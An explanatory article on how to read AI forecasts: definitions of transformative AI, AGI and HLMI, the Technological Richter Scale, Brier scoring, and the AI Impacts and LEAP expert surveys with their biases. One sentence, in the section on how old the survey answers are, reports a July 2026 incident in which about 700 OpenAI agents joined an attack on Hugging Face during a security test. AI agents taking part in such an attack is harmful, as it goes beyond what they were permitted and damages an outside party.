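# How likely is AI to transform the world? Weighing surveys, forecasters, sceptics and markets

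## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, programming or reading an X-ray. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and investors have tried to estimate how much further AI will advance and how it will affect work, wealth and politics. Some publish probabilities and dates, while others reveal their expectations indirectly through the prices they pay for bonds or shares.

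Informed groups expect human-level AI at dates decades apart. Their opinions about its consequences depend on more than the date, since some people who expect very capable systems still expect effects no larger than those of electricity, spread over decades. Part of this variation is disagreement about the future, but much of it arises because people use the same name for different questions, or because readers mistake one kind of number for another.

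### Capability, adoption and effect

Whether AI will transform the world depends on what AI systems will be able to do, how quickly people will adopt them, and how much their use will change output and society. These are separate questions, though writers often confuse them. For self-driving cars, capability is whether a car can drive without human help, adoption is the share of trips such cars make, and the effect is the change in drivers' incomes, road deaths and the price of a ride. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in cars that needed no human intervention within their operating limits. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimated that this was about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The capability existed in a few cities, but adoption was too low for any effect to be found in national statistics.

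Murphy and colleagues run LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. They sort their questions along these lines, with further categories for inputs such as investment and for broad scenarios. When they ask about the general level of AI progress in 2030, they tell respondents to consider capabilities alone, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from being used for tasks it can already do. They count a system as having a capability only if it is about as reliable as a professional and its computing cost is no higher than that professional's salary for the same time.

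Two economists might agree that by 2035 AI will do any office task as well as a good professional, but disagree about how quickly it will be adopted. One may be thinking of hospitals that take fifteen years to replace a records system, and the other of new firms built around AI from the start. Even if they agreed about adoption too, they could still disagree about AI's effect on the economy, and no test of its office skills would settle that. For example, suppose office work accounts for half the time it takes to get a building from the first sketch to the opening. If AI cut that half to nothing, the project would go only twice as fast, because pouring concrete and waiting for inspectors would take as long as before. One economist expects most of the economy to look like this, while the other expects AI to shrink the slow half too, through robots, new materials and cheaper research.

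Disagreement on all of these points contributes to the argument between those who see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the car, and those who expect superintelligence, systems far more able than any human. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) traces the most urgent current disputes over AI policy to this argument.

### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

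Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, introduced the first term at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, for AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. LessWrong's forum entry *Transformative AI* makes the same distinction. Either can occur without the other. Karnofsky wanted his term to cover systems that lack many human abilities, provided that their consequences are large enough. His list of cases, which LessWrong reproduces, includes surveillance technology or autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive such a transition.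 An AGI would change very little if it cost too much to run or if a government tightly restricted its use.

The bar for transformative AI is higher than the phrase suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a far smaller change. To show how large a change the definition requires, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

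"Comparable" is still a vague word. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what an advance in AI would have to cause to qualify. Muehlhauser's date refers to when the AI is developed, and he noted that its full impact might still lie ahead at that point, more or less locked in. So someone who forecasts transformative AI by 2040 in his sense need not think the world will look transformed by then. Other writers use the term for much smaller changes. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* applies it to any AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", a test that the internet would arguably pass.

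Surveys of AI researchers mostly use another term for an ability, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom coined it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) because they wanted a term that wasn't associated with any group or opinion. Later researchers kept the abbreviation but changed the event it refers to. The surveys by the research group AI Impacts, including *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), use the same, much stricter definition. The definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) falls between the two. Definitions of AGI also vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives two, one in the main text and one in a footnote.

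| Source and term | Work that AI must do | Standard of comparison | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | None |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, HLMI | Every task, unaided | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, HLMI | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 | None |
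| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI, main text | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI, footnote | The vast majority of non-physical work tasks | Better than the top human performance | None |

These differences in wording can easily shift a forecast by decades. Under the "every task" wording, a single task that machines can't do, perhaps some rare kind of surgery, is enough to delay HLMI, while a 90% threshold can be met even if one task in ten always needs a human. HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys includes physical work and therefore requires good robots, while AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it does not. Anyone who quotes the institute's date for AGI with the footnote's wording is describing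 a different event, which is harder in one respect, because the standard is the best human rather than a very good one, and easier in another, because there is no limit on cost.

Even a careful definition can be vague. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified whether "most" referred to professions or to the professions in which most people work, and one of their experts objected that nobody could say what a typical human was. The AI Impacts wording concerns what is feasible, whether or not any employer makes the change. The same surveys include a separate question about "full automation of labour", which is about occupations instead of tasks. In principle, machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also fill every occupation, but respondents may not see it that way.

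### The Technological Richter Scale

These definitions don't help much in comparing a large effect with a very large one, so Murphy and colleagues borrow the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original passage in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10, as seismologists rank earthquakes. Each level has roughly ten times the impact of the one below, and higher levels are correspondingly rarer. His examples include a half-formed thought in the shower at level 1, a leading brand of windscreen wipers at level 5, and the video recorder at close to level 7.

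Arguments about AI concern the upper levels. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity or the car. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, one that altered the course of history, with agriculture as the standard example. Level 10 is a new epoch for the planet, comparable to the rise of humans. Silver would put AI at this level if it replaced humans as the dominant power on Earth. Murphy and colleagues list the Industrial Revolution at level 9, so transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense starts at about level 9. On this scale, someone who compares AI to electricity is predicting something about a tenth as large. The levels measure only size, so a catastrophe and a golden age could both be a 10.

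The scale is a convenience, and there is no objective way to measure where a technology falls on it. Murphy and colleagues regard their question about it as inherently subjective and will never score the answers. Mowshowitz finds the scale useful but disputes some of the placings. Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s, while Mowshowitz would give it a low 6 at best, below the microwave oven. Mowshowitz also doubts that AI could reach level 9 and stop there, because systems that capable would soon bring about a 10. If he is right, levels 9 and 10 are hardly separate outcomes for AI.

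Averages on a scale like this can mislead. If one person is certain of level 8 and another gives even odds to levels 7 and 9, both forecasts average 8. But if each step really is a tenfold increase in impact, and level 7 counts as one unit, the first person expects 10 units and the second expects (1 + 100) / 2, or 50.5.

### Probabilities, medians and conditions

A probability measures how confident a forecaster is, and it usually covers only one part of a wider range of outcomes. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver gave a roughly 25% chance that AI astonishes everyone fairly soon, a 25% chance that it does so after one to three decades, and a 50% chance that it becomes more important than the internet or the car but leaves human dynamics broadly as they are. His probability of an astonishing outcome is therefore about 25% or about 50%, depending on the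 deadline. Even the least dramatic of the three outcomes belongs near the top of level 8.

When asked for a date, forecasters commonly give a median and two quartiles. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2045, with quartiles of 2035 and 2070, thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2045, a 25% chance that it will come before 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come after 2070 or never. To summarise a group, analysts usually take the median of the individual medians. The spread of those medians measures how far people disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Every member of a panel could give a median of 2045 and still be very unsure of it. Murphy and colleagues warn against treating the spread as a confidence interval.

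Some forecasts are conditional, and headlines tend to report the date without the condition. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median year of 2050. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The overall probability of AGI doesn't reach 50% until much later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

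Forecasts about what other people will say are also easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of their panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, and their report at first presented the average answer as the probability of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the respondents had given no such probability. A person can be sure that 30% of a panel will choose "rapid progress" and still think those panellists are wrong. The institute changed the wording. Its AGI question is similar, because the event being forecast is more than half of the panellists agreeing that AGI exists.

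Forecasts also depend on the form in which people are asked to answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* used two framings, asking either how likely HLMI is within a given number of years or how many years it will take to reach a given probability. A perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve both ways, but few people have such a curve in mind. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), describes an earlier survey in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the answer had to take the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000. The second format included sample odds, such as those of a lightning strike, which may explain much of the difference. Either way, the respondents seem unlikely to have held a firm opinion beforehand.

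### Calibration and the Brier score

One event cannot show that a probability was wrong, because things with a 20% chance do happen, but a long record of forecasts can. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predicted, so that about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance took place. Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

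The Brier score, which Murphy and colleagues use for yes-or-no questions, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

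The rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and reports certainty, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. But a forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known. Nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of AGI, so a good score on questions that closed within a year or two is at most indirect evidence of skill at predicting it.

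### The kinds of evidence

Surveys of AI researchers collect opinions, mainly about capability, from people who know the technology at first hand. Expert panels and forecasting platforms ask more often and add superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Some modellers extrapolate trends in computing power and AI performance, while sceptics doubt that the trends will hold or that they measure the right thing. The record of past predictions about AI gives some idea of how much to trust such forecasts. Economists' models turn assumptions about automation into estimates of growth. Those who call AI a normal technology reason from how slowly earlier inventions spread through factories and offices. Data on AI use show how far adoption has come and whether output has changed with it. Real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation, should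 rise if investors expect much faster growth. Bond and share prices around major AI announcements show whether the news changed what investors expect.

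## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, making it the longest-running survey of its kind. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the strict "every task" sense, by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Other respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation, and gave much later dates.

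| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 (middle answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for 2024 from Portfolio, which gives 2059 for the 2022 round. The 2016 figure for occupations is the middle answer of 100 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, whereas the later figures come from averaged curves. The HLMI dates are also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so someone who thinks a war or a ban on AI research is likely should give a lower probability for every year.

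### Invitations and questions

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, everyone it could find contact details for who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. Earlier rounds had covered only two of those conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts offered $50 for a completed survey and sent several reminders, and 15% of those it contacted took part. For the newest round it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

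No respondent sees the whole survey. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that it can ask about many things without making the survey too long. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, though critics have sometimes taken the small number of answers to a question as a sign that most people skipped it.

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions, which lets it test how the wording affects their answers. Some respondents get the question about tasks, and others get the one about occupations. Some estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimate the probability for a given number of years ahead. If two randomly chosen groups give very different answers to nearly the same question, most of the difference must come from the wording.

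### From answers to a single year

Each respondent supplies only a few points, so AI Impacts estimates the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to that person's answers. Two numbers determine the whole curve, which gives the person's implied probability for any year. AI Impacts then averages the probabilities for each year over all respondents, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combined 1,714 people's answers about HLMI in this way.

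If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2050. The first researcher's own 50% date might be 2032, and the third's 2100. So a headline date of 2042 doesn't mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then, or that many of them would name a year near 2042.

The choice of curve matters most for respondents who expect a long wait. A respondent might give a 2% chance within 10 years, 5% within 20 and 15% within 40, without saying when the chance will reach 50%. The date used in the average then depends on the shape of the gamma curve. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He found that both the fitting and the averaging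 require judgement calls, and he advises against reducing the result to one year.

### Every task and every occupation

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time HLMI arrives, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Both questions are only about what is feasible, so slow adoption can't justify a later date for occupations.

Respondents in 2023 put the two events in the opposite order, 69 years apart. Their average probability for HLMI reached 50% in 2047. By the argument above, the probability for occupations should also have been at least 50% by then, but it reached 10% in 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts had assigned them at random, and the groups were far too large for chance to explain the gap.

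Differences in how the questions were presented could explain some of the gap between the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. The people asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for several particular jobs, and thinking about details such as what a surgeon does in an emergency may well have made them more cautious about all jobs. "Every task" is more abstract and easily read as "nearly every task", though Mowshowitz stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that the literal wording sets a high bar. An occupation may also bring to mind licences, liability and customers who prefer a human, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Nobody has tested which of these explanations is right.

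The gap narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 years in 2024, the newest round, but the ratio between the two waits rose slightly. In 2022, researchers thinking about occupations expected to wait 142 years, while those thinking about HLMI expected to wait 38, a ratio of about 3.7. In 2024, the waits were 74 and 18 years, a ratio of about 4.1. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey remain unsure why the gap exists.

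Newspapers usually report the HLMI date and leave out the one from the question about occupations. There seems to be no good reason for this, since the occupations question is at least as concrete and went to the same kind of people. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions for 2023 and arrived at a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is too wide to help much with planning, but it describes the answers better than the single date of 2047 does.

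### Years and probabilities

Researchers as a group also give different forecasts depending on whether AI Impacts asks them for years or for probabilities. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports a combined forecast of 29 years (about 2051) from those asked for years and 46 years (about 2068) from those asked for probabilities.

One possible explanation is that people asked for the probability of a strange event start from a low number and don't move far enough from it, while people asked for a year can't express their doubt that way. The headline date of about 2060 combined the two groups' answers. By using only one form of the question, AI Impacts could have moved that date eight or nine years earlier or later, which is more than it changed between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

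AI Impacts asks both kinds of question in every round and has kept the wording almost identical, so a change in the predicted date between rounds is unlikely to come from the wording. This consistency doesn't show which kind of question better captures what researchers believe, if they have a settled belief at all.

### The researchers who did not reply

A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias, because those who reply may differ from those who don't. Grace answers that the rate is ordinary. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, with about 10% to be expected when more than 20,000 people are invited, and a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%. The rate is ordinary, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a survey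 with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample.

Her comparisons of respondents with non-respondents are better evidence. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People with first degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner than others did, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

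Grace also considered whether people alarmed about AI were more likely to respond. Only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Those who had given the subject little or no thought put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, at a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence against the claim that activists produced the 5% figure, but people who expect rapid progress may still be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI.

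Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because AI Impacts draws names from conferences where those companies now publish less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. If academics also forecast later dates, a sample with more company researchers would give earlier ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would bias the results in the other direction. Company researchers also have more to gain from such optimism. Nobody knows how large either effect is, but non-response can hardly explain the gap between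 the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents from the same pool to the two questions.

### Expertise and fifteen minutes

Researchers who publish at these conferences know what current systems can do and which problems remain unsolved. But forecasting HLMI also requires judging investment, computer chips and future discoveries several decades ahead, and a specialist in image recognition has no obvious advantage there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI itself. The researchers' shorter-term forecasts can be checked. The 2023 respondents, for example, gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment processing site from scratch and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work.

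Estimating what HLMI would do to the world takes the respondents even further outside their field, and economists' views on such questions deserve at least as much weight. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. Half of the respondents put the chance at 40% or less that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" by taking over the work of improving AI.

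The survey takes about 15 minutes, so respondents have only a minute or two for a question about the distant future of all human work. Before each round, AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, which helps to catch misunderstandings but doesn't give respondents more time to reflect. More thought might not change the answers much, since respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject gave risk estimates similar to the others' or somewhat higher. Repeated panels, which return to the same people and collect their reasons, give respondents more opportunity to reflect.

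Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates, and thinks respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far wrong. In the 2023 paper, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, she and her colleagues said that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". She still defends the survey, arguing that governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Her argument is a reason to consult the survey, but it doesn't make 2042 a good estimate.

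### Disagreement and the direction of change

AI researchers disagree widely, which averages of their answers don't show. When Grace plotted each person's curve for HLMI in 2022, the curves filled almost the whole chart, so for nearly any year and any probability, somebody roughly held that view. Their opinions about danger vary as much. In the December 2024 round, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is too strong if it means the survey is worthless to an outsider. A politician could learn from it that some serious researchers expect HLMI within twenty years and some don't.

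The survey is also fairly good evidence of how opinion has moved. The 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. Eight of those 27 years reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect changed opinion, nearly all of it after 2022. The largest shift, 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, so some of the shift may come from new respondents.

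The change in the following round is easier to interpret because the six venues stayed the same. The HLMI date moved five years closer and the date for occupations 18 years closer. A lower response rate may have altered the sample somewhat, but the decline in company researchers taking part would probably have pushed the dates later. The shift is hard to explain unless many researchers had become more impressed by AI.

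### How old the answers are

By October 2026 the newest answers were 22 months old. They predate events such as the July 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security test. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the incident alongside the survey's results. Even a quick survey can become outdated before it closes. When the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning its panel on 20 April 2026, the best AI model on record could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR, which tests AI models, had added a newer model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, to its results.

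The delay matters more if opinion kept changing after the last survey. The HLMI date moved five years in the 14 months between the last two rounds, and at that pace a survey taken in October 2026 would give about 2034. But the date had moved only about a year between 2016 and 2022, so the pace is too irregular to extrapolate. The 2034 figure only indicates how far out of date 2042 could be.

A newer poll used a different definition, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at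 least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Unlike AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, this leaves out physical work and sets no limit on cost, so a researcher could, without contradiction, tell Cybernews that AGI has arrived and AI Impacts that HLMI is decades away.

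## Panels of experts and superforecasters, and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts mostly questions different people in each round, so its survey can't easily show whether individual researchers have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, it asks the same people five or six questions and has them explain their answers in writing. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets anyone make a forecast and revise it at any time. Prediction markets let people bet on the outcome. These sources are more up to date than the survey of researchers, but their forecasts differ. In 2026, LEAP's experts and Metaculus users gave dates for AGI about two decades apart.

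### Who is on the panel

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Murphy and colleagues looked for people a government would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

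Panellists have more time and more incentive to think carefully than respondents to AI Impacts' 15-minute survey. Experts receive about $167 for each survey and spend a median of 44 minutes on it, while superforecasters spend a median of 90 minutes. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked, using scoring rules such as the Brier score.

The panel is no better protected against non-response bias. Of about 4,000 people on the institute's recruitment lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey, a lower rate than AI Impacts achieved in its newest round. Some others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has given much attention to risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues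 adjusted the weights to correct for both differences and found that the results hardly changed. This is reassuring about those two groups, but weighting can't correct for differences between the people in a group who responded and those who didn't. If economists who think the subject is overblown decline to take part, giving more weight to the economists who did take part won't make up for the missing opinions.

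The four kinds of expert gave surprisingly similar forecasts. Economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI and company staff for optimism, and Field and colleagues found such a split between universities and companies in their interviews. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the expert groups were so small that a moderate difference between them could easily go unnoticed.

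### The size of AI's impact by 2040

In its eighth survey (Wave 8, 20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The table gives the average answers. The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

| Level by 2040 | Comparable technology | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
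| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Electricity, the car | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, or something smaller | 30% | 34.5% |

The experts considered level 8, where AI is about as important as electricity, the most likely single level. But they also gave a combined 35% to levels 9 and 10, which count as transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, and 30% to AI being no more important than credit cards or social media.

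The highest levels contribute most of the expected impact, even though they are less likely. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and level 7 again counts as one unit, then level 8 in the experts' forecast contributes 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 units, level 9 contributes 0.24 × 100 = 24, and level 10 contributes 0.11 × 1,000 = 110. About four-fifths of the total comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The scale is far too vague for the exact figures to mean much, but the accuracy of the 11% matters more than the accuracy of the 35% for estimating the expected size of AI's impact.

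The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among these experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. Each level on the scale represents ten times the impact of the one below, so a rise of 0.39 means a typical impact about two and a half times as large. The level that superforecasters most often rated most likely rose from 7 to 8. The average among members of the public barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

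The same people answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the change. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The rise is therefore a modest net result of people moving in both directions, over nine months in which AI systems improved a great deal. The institute will never score this question, so it could offer prizes only for well-written explanations, which gives panellists less reason to get the numbers right.

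Later waves asked about effects that are easier to measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the survey of June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. They have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5%, compared with about 35 years at 2%. Growth of 5% is still far below the 30% a year that economists often use as the threshold for explosive growth. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Panellists didn't expect people to feel much better off. No group's median forecast for average life satisfaction worldwide exceeded 6.1 out of 10 in any scenario, compared with 5.44 in 2025.

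Part of the probability on level 10 could reflect fear of disaster, since the scale measures only the size of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) suggests that this part is small. It reports experts' forecasts of a catastrophe due to AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both medians are well below 11%, but the comparison is loose because the 11% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise.

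### The date for AGI

Wave 8 also produced the figure people quote most often from LEAP, a median year of 2050 for AGI. Panellists first gave the probability that AGI will exist before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then assumed that it will, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that AGI arrives this century, gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Reporting that "the median expert expects AGI by 2050" therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which happens in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability for that year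 was about 40%.

These products are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100, and, if it does, a 30%, 90% and 50% chance of having arrived by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 27%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 27%. The error disappears if the panellists who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person is then the median on both questions. That pattern seems natural, so the true figure for 2050 is probably not far from 40%.

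The forecasts are for when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. The second definition of AGI in the institute's footnote also leaves some doubt about which event the dates describe.

The same survey asked when an AI model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expect AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about twenty years before they expect AGI. They seem to doubt mostly that AI will soon move from well-defined software tasks to nearly everything that lawyers, managers and other professionals do at a desk, at an acceptable cost. They may be too cautious about the software tasks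 as well. Their median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

### Shares of the panel and probabilities

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every freelance software engineer. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030 and 28% would choose the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

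The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose "rapid" can be far from the probability she gives rapid progress. For example, she might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share would then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. A colleague who is certain that progress won't be rapid might still answer 23%, because he thinks that 23% of the panel are enthusiasts who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Under the original wording, a reader would have thought that she gave rapid progress a 36% chance rather than 23%, and that he gave it 23% rather than zero.

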